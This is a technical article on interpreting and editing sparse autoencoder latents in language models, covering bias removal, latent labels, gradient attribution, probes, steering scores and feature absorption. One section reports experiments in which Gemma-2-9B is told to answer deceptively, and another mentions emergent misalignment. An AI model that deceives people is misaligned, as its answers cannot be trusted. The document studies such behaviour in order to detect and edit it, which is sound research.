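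A researcher who replied to the critics agreed that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but argued that SHIFT still worked as intended, because the ablation removed gender thoroughly enough for the effect to survive retraining. If SHIFT worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, though, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. The researcher considered the results without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and wanted tests on other tasks. The researcher did see one advantage over word deletion, which requires an editor to know about the bias beforehand. SHIFT's list of influential latents can expose a bias that nobody had noticed.

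The criticism matters most for concepts that have no characteristic words. One of the critics' examples is the difference between sycophancy and correctness in a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. No list of words separates answers that please the user from answers that are right. A latent that represents this difference would have to come from later layers, and the passages that activate it most might not reveal the difference, because many answers are both pleasing and right.

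For such concepts, the most relevant result is that ablating the 45 latents outside the embeddings raised accuracy in the worst group from 24.4% to 58.5%. The effect therefore did not depend entirely on the embedding latents. However, latents in later layers can also track particular words, as the one for "RN" does, so the result does not show whether a person could recognise the right latents for something like sycophancy.

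### Where labels mislead

A label describes a latent's strongest activations, but ablating the latent removes the weak ones too. Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens, with an activation of 20 on 50 tokens about volcanoes and 2 on the other 9,950, which are about heat in general. The top passages all mention volcanoes, so the label does too. But the weak activations add up to 19,900 out of a total of 20,900, so 95% of the activation that zero-ablation removes comes from the tokens about heat in general. Showing the explainer some passages with weaker activations makes an overly narrow label less likely, provided that the explainer gives them enough weight.

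The label also depends on which texts are in the collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in which different datasets led to inconsistent descriptions.

A description can fit every passage on which a latent fires and still overstate what the latent covers. A latent labelled "female first names" may not fire on "Marie" because a narrower latent for French names fires instead. The top passages can't reveal this gap, since the latent fires on all of them. Zeroing this latent to remove female names will leave "Marie" in place. The test with generated sentences can expose such gaps only if the sentences include a name that the latent misses and someone looks at the individual results instead of the average.

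The more basic problem is that a latent can fire on one concept and promote another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that fires on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based on its inputs would be "business". Someone who wanted the model to write less about war would not find the latent by that label, and someone who amplified it to get more business writing might get writing about war. There is evidence that such mismatches are more than occasional. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Jing Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that neurons which Bills and colleagues had described lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

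High scores can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, so high scores on such evaluations are weak evidence that training has found directions that matter to the model.

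### Descriptions based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose to describe latents by the tokens they promote or suppress. Their first method, VocabProj, applies the model's own output step to the latent's decoder direction dᵢ:

w = U · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and the matrix U turns the rescaled vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. The explainer describes the latent based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The method skips the layers between the latent and the output, which may be why it does worse for latents in early layers.

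The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, clamps the latent at a high value, runs the model again and records how much each token's score has changed on average. The explainer then gets the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this means processing about 17 million tokens with a latent clamped, while VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication per latent. Both methods still need an explainer to write each description, but neither has to search a large collection for passages that activate the latent.

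To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added a test of effects:

1. They amplified a latent at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". This gave 12 short texts.
2. They did the same with two other latents, chosen at random.
3. GPT-4o mini read the description of the first latent and picked the set of texts that matched it. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

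The two tests covered thousands of latents from Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, as well as neurons from a version of Llama. MaxAct descriptions better predicted what activates a latent, while descriptions from the two output-based methods better predicted what amplifying it does. The differences often reached 15 to 30%. Giving the explainer both kinds of information, or joining the descriptions, worked best overall. On Gemma-2, these combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% in both tests.

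The best descriptions still failed fairly often on the test of effects. GPT-4o mini matched them to the right set of texts about 66% of the time for latents in the residual stream, and 45 to 50% of the time for latents in the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons). Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the test may explain some of these failures. GPT-4o mini also wrote the descriptions, so the scores may partly reflect its own habits of wording. The test covers only amplification, so a description that passes it may not predict what the model loses when an editor turns the latent off.

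In a manual comparison of 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, MaxAct and VocabProj gave similar descriptions for 41. For 23, the output-based VocabProj description was a broader version of the MaxAct one, and for another 23 the two described different but compatible aspects. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. For one latent, MaxAct gave references to political events and milestones, while VocabProj gave days, weeks and months. Disagreement is probably greater across the whole dictionary, because the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

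Output-based descriptions can also cover latents that MaxAct cannot. In some of the Gemma-2 dictionaries, up to 29% of the latents never fired on the texts that Neuronpedia used, so MaxAct had no passages from which to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens these latents promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the inactive latents they tried in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. For nearly three quarters of the latents they activated, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Activating a latent with such an unusual input does not show that it matters in ordinary writing.

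Both methods describe effects only in terms of tokens, so they suit latents for topics better than latents for features like a word's position in a text. They are useful to an editor mainly as a check. If a latent is labelled "volcanoes" but promotes mostly punctuation, it is a poor choice for making the model write about volcanoes. SHIFT's judges already had a similar check, because they saw which tokens each ablation affected as well as the top passages.

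### Can a language model replace the person?

SHIFT's judges labelled each latent and also decided whether it was relevant, which depends on the task. A latent for nursing words helps tell nurses from professors, but it would be a candidate for ablation if the task were to judge how well someone writes. A language model could make this decision from descriptions of the task and the latent. There is little reason to delegate the decision for 67 latents, but a person would need days to read the 1,000 candidates that Wang and colleagues steered with one at a time.

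The SHIFT experiments compare the human judges with the automatic rule in the table that used balanced labels, but not with a language model. From the same list of 67 latents, the rule selected the 55 with the largest effect on how well the classifier's output predicted gender. On Pythia, both selections gave 88.5% accuracy on professions, but the human selection did better in the worst group, with 76.0% against 62.9%. On Gemma, the rule's selection did better on both measures, with 80.8% against 76.0% on professions and 56.7% against 50.0% in the worst group. The two selections must have overlapped heavily, so these differences come from a few latents, and neither approach is clearly better.

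This is still a good result for the human judges, because they used only the latents' passages and effects. The rule required labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors, and an editor who has those can train the classifier on balanced data instead. A language model in the judges' place would not need those biographies either.

Testing whether a language model could replace people in choosing latents would require giving both the same list of latents and comparing the edited classifiers, preferably on a bias that neither knows about. Comparing only their labels would not be enough. Both could wrongly label a latent for plural nouns "politics", and if they disagreed only about latents with little influence, their edits would have almost the same effect.

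Some edits may not need a judge. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller used automatic rankings to pick latents in Gemma-2 9B. Ablating the latents with the highest attributions reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions, while the model could still recognise what names indicate about a person's background. But Shan and Mueller had chosen the biases in advance and could measure them. A human or automatic judge is most valuable when no such measure exists, which is also when it is hardest to tell whether the judge was right.

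## Ranking latents by their effect on the output

Some behaviours can be measured by a number, such as the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. An editor can then zero a latent, run the model again and measure how much the number changes, which does not require interpreting the latent's label or activations. Doing this for thousands of latents is slow. Attribution, which SHIFT used to list candidate latents, estimates the change for all of them at once without editing any.

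### One backward pass for the whole dictionary

Let F(x) be the number in question, as a function of the activation vector x at the dictionary's layer. It could be the logarithm of the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The gradient ∇F is a vector that gives how steeply F rises along each coordinate of x. For a small step v,

F(x + v) − F(x) ≈ v · ∇F(x)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Zero-ablating latent i takes the step v = −fᵢdᵢ, because it removes the latent's activation times its decoder direction. The attribution is therefore

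Aᵢ = −fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇F)

The estimated effect of removing a latent is its activation times the slope of the output along the latent's direction, with the sign reversed because the edit removes its contribution. If the latent fires on several tokens, the estimate is the sum of the terms for each token. Averaging over prompts gives a score for a whole task.

In the earlier invented example, the bridge and weather latents have activations 3 and 2 and directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of F is (0.1, −0.2, 0.5), the slope along the bridge direction is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10. The bridge latent's attribution is then −3 × (−0.10) = +0.30, so ablating it should raise F by about 0.30. The slope along the weather direction is −0.12 + 0.40 = 0.28, which gives an attribution of −2 × 0.28 = −0.56, so ablating the weather latent should lower F by about 0.56. The weather latent has the larger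 estimated effect on F, although its activation is lower.

The method takes little compute because all latents at a given token use the same gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes ∇F at every token in one backward pass from F through the layers. Each latent then needs only a dot product. Testing the latents by ablation would take a separate run of the model for each latent that fires. If about 40 latents fire on a typical token, a 20-token prompt could need up to 800 runs.

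A latent's attribution score depends on the edit. Clamping the latent at α adds (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, so its attribution is (α − fᵢ)(dᵢ · ∇F). Steering adds a fixed amount s of the direction, so its attribution is s(dᵢ · ∇F), which does not depend on the latent's activation fᵢ. A latent that never fires on the target texts has zero attribution for ablation, since there is nothing to remove, but may have a large attribution for steering.

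### Integrated gradients

A slope describes how the output changes near the current activation, but ablation may move the activation far from there. Suppose that F = 1 − e^(−f), where f is a latent's activation, and that f is 5. The curve is almost flat at that point, so the attribution is only −0.03, but setting f to zero lowers F by 0.99.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope over the whole way from the original activation to the edited one:

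Aᵢ = −fᵢ × (average of dᵢ · ∇F at the points x − t fᵢdᵢ, for t from 0 to 1)

With infinitely many points, this gives the exact effect. In the example, ten evenly spaced points already give −0.98. The method helps most when the output has levelled off, for instance because the model is nearly certain of its answer.

The drawback is that each latent has its own path, so a single backward pass can no longer score every latent in the dictionary. An editor can instead shrink all the latents together, for example in ten steps, which takes ten backward passes in total. Each latent's score then measures its effect while the other latents are also shrinking, which is a different edit from ablating that latent alone.

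### What activation data leave open

Rankings by activation use only the activations and outputs that occur when the model reads ordinary prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such data cannot, in general, determine what an edit will do.

In one of their examples, the activation vector has two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output equals the second one. Raising only the first coordinate has no effect on the output, even though the two rise together in the data. The data would look the same if the output equalled the first coordinate, or the average of the two. More prompts would not distinguish these cases, because the coordinates differ only when someone edits them.

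The general proof is similar. If an edit moves the activations partly at right angles to every difference between activation vectors in the data, we can add to F a term that is zero on all the data and takes any value we choose after the edit. Both functions fit the data equally well, so the effect of the edit could be any number, positive or negative. Only an assumption that rules out such extra terms could narrow down the effect.

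Guo and colleagues found that over 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length falls outside the data in this sense. But their prompts came in groups of at most 11, whose differences span at most 10 dimensions, while each token's activation vector has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions. An editor who has the model's weights can avoid the problem, because the weights determine F for every activation vector, including those that no prompt produces.

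### Three errors in a probe's prediction

A linear probe can turn activation data into a prediction about an edit. One fits the slope of the output on a latent's score and multiplies it by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution always splits exactly into three parts, and give a small example of each:

| Source of error | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
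|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | +1 | +3 |
| Omitted variable | (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | +1 | 0 |
| Edit and slope vary together | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

Curvature matters because a probe fits a straight line to the data. On the curve x³, for example, the straight line between the points at x = −1 and x = 1 has a slope of 1, while the curve itself has a slope of 3 at both points.

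An omitted variable is anything that varies with the latent in the data but doesn't change during the edit. The probe's estimate of the latent's effect includes the effects of these variables. They should be common in sparse autoencoders, where one concept may be split among several latents that tend to fire together. They also arise across tokens, when the probe reads one position and the edit changes another.

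The last error arises only when the size of the edit differs between prompts. This happens in ablation, which removes a lot where the latent fires strongly and nothing where it is inactive. If the output is also more sensitive to the latent where it fires strongly, multiplying the average edit by the average slope understates the attribution.

The last row of the table also shows a weakness of attribution. Half the time the activation is 2, and setting it to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The other half of the time nothing changes. The true average effect is therefore −0.5, as the probe predicts. The attribution is twice as large because the curve flattens as the activation falls toward zero. Guo and colleagues define the attribution as the value to predict, but someone editing the model cares about the actual change in the output.

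### Gradients and probes in four models

They therefore also compared both predictions with real edits in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a dictionary for the residual stream at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks covered facts such as capitals, languages and birthplaces; word tasks such as antonyms and last letters; patterns within the prompt; and arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated the predictions on another 1,755.

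The candidate latents came from FDFI, a statistical method that scores each latent's importance for the output while allowing for correlations between latents. Like the correlation and the difference in means, it uses only activations and outputs. Guo and colleagues zero-ablated the candidates one at a time. The probe used the latent's score at the last prompt token, while the gradient covered all tokens except the first.

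| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient did far better than the probe on every model. A prediction of zero counts as a miss, and the probe predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the last token, so its 17 to 35% shouldn't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% of the candidates or slightly more had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of almost zero, nearly always because the latent was inactive at the last token.

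A probe confined to one token may be a weak baseline. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to scores averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. Averaging removed almost all of the blindness, but these probes still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and had the opposite sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

On some models, the gradient predicted the sign of a change more reliably than its size. Within a task, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only about 0.6 on the Gemma models. For the Gemma models, ranking by attribution should separate important latents from unimportant ones, but it may put the important ones in the wrong order.

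Steering gave an even more one-sided result. For 380 combinations of latent and task, the gradient predicted the effect of a very small push almost perfectly, and was closer than the probe in every case. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient's accuracy is unsurprising, and less informative than the size of the probe's error, because the gradient is by definition the effect of a very small push, and these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

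### The latent that ranked 23rd

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI picked 39 latents for the task of naming a country's language. Zero-ablating the one it ranked first raises the probability to 0.353, while zero-ablating the 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first edit changes the activations four times as much. The changes predicted from one backward pass, 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, were close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

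Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that considered only tasks where the latents picked by attribution had done better than FDFI's, so it is not evidence that attribution usually ranks latents better. The example also shows that a large effect can have an unexpected direction. The 23rd latent was suppressing the right answer, so ablating it to make the model forget what language people speak in Turkey would have the opposite effect. Attribution gives the sign of an effect as well as its size, and an editor should not discard the sign.

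A broader test compared the rankings across 28 combinations of model and task. A ranking succeeded if it put first the candidate with the largest response to steering per unit of push. At a push of one standard deviation of the latent's score, attribution succeeded in all 28 combinations, FDFI in 4 and the probe's slope in 2, while picking at random would succeed in about 3. When the push equalled the latent's highest activation, attribution succeeded in 16, FDFI in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. At five times that push, attribution succeeded in 5.

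They also ablated sets of up to ten latents on prompts they had not used to compute the attribution scores. In all 28 combinations, ablating the sets with the highest attributions changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. It also had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by the difference in means in 24 combinations, and a larger effect than ablating those chosen by FDFI in 23. The advantage over FDFI was less certain, because FDFI's sets had the larger average effect on Gemma-2-2B and the interval for the overall difference included zero.

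Attribution had an advantage in this test because it selects latents by the same quantity that the test measures. A larger change is also not necessarily a better edit. Guo and colleagues say that the value of a larger effect depends on the editor's goal, and these figures don't measure whether the model could still do other things after the ablation.

### Steep slopes on silent latents

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested gradients on deception, and their results at first seem less favourable to using gradients. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the 16,384 latents at layer 20 in two ways. The first ranking scored each latent by |w · dᵢ|, the alignment of its direction dᵢ with the weights w of a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The second scored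 each latent by |dᵢ · ∇M|, where M is the margin by which the model prefers "True" to "False".

The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100 latents shared 12, which is well above the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how many of the model's answers flipped:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Learned mask, based on alignment and activation | 17.6% |
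| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations flipped 18.1%, so 16 latents reproduced most of its effect. But the latents with the steepest gradients did no better than those that resembled the probe.

The gradient ranking leaves out the activation, so this result does not show that attribution fails for ablation. A latent that never fires can rank first by slope, |dᵢ · ∇M|, even though its attribution Aᵢ is zero. The ranking also ignores sign, so a set may include some latents that push the answer towards "True" and others that push it towards "False", and ablating them together cancels part of the effect. Tiwari and colleagues mention both possibilities. They say the shared latents succeed because these are both active and aligned with the probe, although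 neither ranking measures activation. A more direct test would ablate the 16 latents with the largest activation times slope in one direction.

Ablating 96 shared latents flipped 31% of the answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked latents had effects of the opposite sign. The model still answered "True" or "False" with high confidence throughout, so garbled output did not cause the decline.

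The flips also did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents apparently supported the answer "True" whether or not it was correct. This was to be expected, because M measures a preference for a word. An editor who wants honest answers would do better to choose an output measure that rises with honesty, such as the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer.

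### The output score

Attribution needs prompts and an answer to measure. An editor who only wants to know whether a latent will do anything when amplified can manage without them. Arad and colleagues proposed an output score for this purpose, which takes one short run of the model per latent:

1. Project the latent's decoder direction onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
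2. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", and add to the latent's activation ten times the highest activation of any latent there.
3. Find the one of the 20 tokens that now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. Take its rank r and probability p, and compute P = (1 − r/|V|) p, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the value of P without the edit.

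The opening is neutral so that none of the 20 tokens is likely before the edit. The value without the edit is then close to zero, so one can skip the last step. The rank also hardly matters when the score is high, because a token with a probability of 0.01 can have at most 99 tokens above it. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is then above 0.999. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely of the 20 tokens after the edit.

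Arad and colleagues pair this with an input score. They take the tokens that most strongly activate a latent and measure what share of them also appear among its 20 projected tokens. A latent that fires on "hair" and has "hair" among its projected tokens has a high input score, even if amplifying it has no effect on the output.

In a sample of latents from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, high input scores and high output scores mostly occurred in different latents. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. This fits the idea that early layers detect what is in the text, while late layers determine the output. However, VocabProj works less well in early layers, so the output score may miss some effects of early latents.

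One latent in layer 8, for instance, fires on the word "primary", and its direction also points to that word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

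A few latents score highly on both, and these often produce words that go with their top token instead of the token itself. Steering with a latent whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. An editor who wants text about contacting people should therefore check what a latent produces, even if its score is high.

### What the generation test measures

To test whether the score predicts good steering, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 openings by up to 20 tokens each. They defined generation success as the number of times any of the latent's 20 projected tokens appeared per text. They chose the steering strength with the best ratio of success to perplexity, excluding strengths that raised success above 3 because these tended to make the text incoherent.

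Without any filter, the average success was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of the latents and raised success by around 0.4. Keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference.

Part of the improvement comes from using later layers. Latents from roughly the last 40% of the layers reached about 0.8 before any filtering, and filtering them by score raised this to the same 1.1 to 1.4.

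The test is also close to the score, because both use the same 20 tokens. If amplifying a latent makes "hair" a very likely next word after one opening, the word will probably also turn up after 50 others. The test does show that the effect carries over to new openings and persists at strengths where the text remains readable. It doesn't measure whether the text is about the intended concept, which may not need any of those tokens. The filter's gains on AxBench are better evidence on that question.

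An output score can therefore help check candidate latents but not find them. It shows that a latent promotes its own tokens, but the editor still has to find a latent whose tokens match the concept. The score is also of little use for predicting the effect of ablation, because a latent that is powerful when amplified may never fire on the texts from which the editor wants to remove something.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

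Good labels may be of limited use for steering if what a latent responds to is so often different from what it does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this across whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure each one's interpretability, they had a language model describe latents and then predict which texts would activate them. To measure its usefulness, they steered with 100 of its latents and had a language model rate the results, as in AxBench.

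Kendall's τ between the dictionaries' rankings by interpretability and by steering was 0.298, where 1 means both rankings put every pair of dictionaries in the same order and −1 means every pair is reversed. The more interpretable of two dictionaries was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. τ was highest for the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 when about 50 latents fired per token, and was around zero or slightly negative when more than 500 fired. These values are uncertain because there were only 15 dictionaries at each sparsity level.

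They suspected that most latents are simply bad for steering, and that this obscures the comparison. So they devised another criterion for choosing latents, the change in token confidence. It starts from the k most probable next tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

This method computes C with and without amplifying each latent, then ranks the latents by the absolute difference. It counts any change in the shape of the model's prediction, regardless of which tokens gain probability, so unlike the output score, it needs no projection onto the vocabulary.

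A low C is not always a sign of confidence, although Wang, Hu and colleagues treat it as one. If the top three tokens each have a probability of 0.3, C is 1.2. If their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005, the model is far more certain, but C is 3.3 because the second and third tokens are so improbable. This does not affect the choice of latents, which ignores the direction of the change in C, but it does affect any attempt to explain why a chosen latent works.

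They report that latents chosen this way steered 52.52% better, on average over the three models, than latents chosen by the output score. The procedure may inflate this large margin, because it divides the latents into tiers by their change in confidence, tests each tier in steering and keeps the best one for each dictionary. For a fair comparison, the best tier must be selected in the same way for any rival criterion. It is also a little surprising that a criterion that ignores content does so well at adding particular concepts. One possible reason is that the latent's description already identifies the concept, so the criterion only has to find the minority of latents that affect the output at all.

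Among the latents with the largest changes in confidence, interpretability and steering were almost uncorrelated (τ close to zero). Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. That conclusion may be too broad, because choosing only latents that steer well leaves less variation to explain, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. The study also compares dictionary averages, so it doesn't show that a clearly labelled latent steers no better than one without a clear label in the same dictionary.

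### Large edits, missing numbers and shared latents

Attribution is least reliable for the strong edits that people often make. Guo and colleagues pushed latents by a multiple of their highest activation and counted how often the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half of that prediction. When the push equalled the highest activation, this happened for between 4 and 24% of FDFI's candidates, depending on the model. At five times the highest activation, it happened for 65 to 74%. The Golden Gate Bridge edit clamped its latent at ten times the highest activation, which is beyond anything they tested. For such edits, attribution can at most shorten the list of candidates, and the editor has to try the remaining latents at the intended strength.

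Adding up attributions introduces a further error because latents interact. For the Turkish prompt, the gradient predicted that ablating a set of ten latents would raise the answer's log-probability by 0.479 standard deviations, but the actual rise was 0.381. The estimate is still useful, but it may not be as close for a hundred latents.

A more basic restriction is that the behaviour must be expressed as a number, F. This is easy when the model answers with one word. For a longer answer, one can take two complete answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable, and define F as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the acceptable one. One backward pass through each answer then scores every latent by how much it raises F. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment had to steer with 1,000 latents one at a time, and this score could have shortened that list first.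 But the score applies only to those two answers. Editing a latent might make one malicious answer less likely without preventing the model from writing another, so the editor still needs to generate new answers after the edit and have someone grade them.

Finally, a latent may have a large effect on the target only because it affects many outputs. If a latent raises the probability of any language's name, it will have a high attribution for "Turkish" after a question about Turkey, and ablating it will also damage the answers about Lebanon and Italy. The remedy is to compute attributions on the retain set too, and to prefer latents that affect the target and little else. This takes only one more backward pass per prompt. However, a latent that does something useful will still look safe to edit if the retain set doesn't test that ability.

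## Why one concept is spread over many latents

Zeroing the best-ranked latent often fails to remove a concept, even when the ranking is good. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. They report, without figures, that ablating a single latent in a preliminary check rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They suggest that other latents carry the same content and that the model can recover it from other tokens. They therefore steered with latents instead, which does not solve the problem of removing a concept.

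### Feature splitting

Large dictionaries tend to divide a concept among narrower latents, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. A latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a word's first letter, a concept that is easy to check. It reports that one dictionary for Gemma-2 2B has a latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". An editor has to ablate both to remove "starts with L".

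To count such splits, they trained probes on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, counting another split whenever the extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the letter's tokens and raises few false alarms.) Sparser dictionaries split letters more often. Danilov and colleagues cite an average of roughly 1.5 to 3 latents per concept from measurements of this kind.

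Splitting alone would be a minor problem, because the pieces are usually easy to recognise and an editor can ablate three latents almost as easily as one.

### The word that the S latent missed

Absorption is harder to notice. At layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S". It classifies tokens by that property with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the model's activations. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

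The direction of latent 1085, the "short" latent, has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of S to the residual stream. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating latent 1085 had a far larger effect than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the model was relying on the letter information that this latent had absorbed.

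An invented example shows how much of a concept can survive when an editor ablates only the general latent. Suppose that 1,000 tokens start with S, that each contains one unit of the S direction, and that the latents supply it as follows:

| Tokens | S from the general latent | S from word latents | S left after ablating the general latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
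| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ablation removes 780 of the 1,000 units, leaving 22% of the concept spread unevenly across the tokens. It changes nothing for 100 tokens, and if 0.6 units are enough to name the letter, the model still succeeds on 300 tokens.

If each word latent covers three tokens, such as "short", "Short" and "SHORT", there are 100 of them, and each supplies 2.2 units on average. The general latent supplies about 350 times as much. Any ranking that averages over the whole target set will therefore put the word latents very low, probably below latents that have nothing to do with spelling. The count of splits also misses them, because a latent that covers three tokens in a thousand hardly changes a probe's F1. An editor could find them by ranking latents separately for each token and combining the top results, but this makes the list much longer.

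Ablating the word latents may remove more than the S information, since latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short". The editor could subtract only that latent's S component, but this requires the probe's direction for S, and an editor who has that direction can remove it from the activations without a dictionary.

### Why sparsity training rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is a + b on "short" and a on other words with S. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the general latent fires at 1 − δ, and the word latent fires at 1 along the direction b + δa. Their sum is

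(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the loss also penalises the sum of the two activations, which is 2 − δ. This sum falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption, so training pushes δ towards 1.

In this version of the proof, the word latent's direction can grow longer without raising the penalty. Many autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1, or multiply the penalty by the length as Templeton and colleagues do. The penalty is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. Training similarly favours absorption in TopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents, because full absorption needs one active latent for "short" instead of two.

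In one experiment, small autoencoders were trained on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one. When a narrower concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing on the cases where both were present. Even when the narrower concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 instead of 1.00 on the shared cases.

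The argument also applies to concepts other than spelling. Every pig is a mammal, so a latent for pigs may absorb part of the direction for mammals. Similarly, if there are latents for particular kinds of deception, they could absorb part of the direction for deception in general. However, Chanin and colleagues tested language models only on first letters.

### Detecting absorption

Their detection method compares the latents with a linear probe for each letter:

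1. Find the letter's main latents, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these tokens, use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

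The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word itself have little effect.

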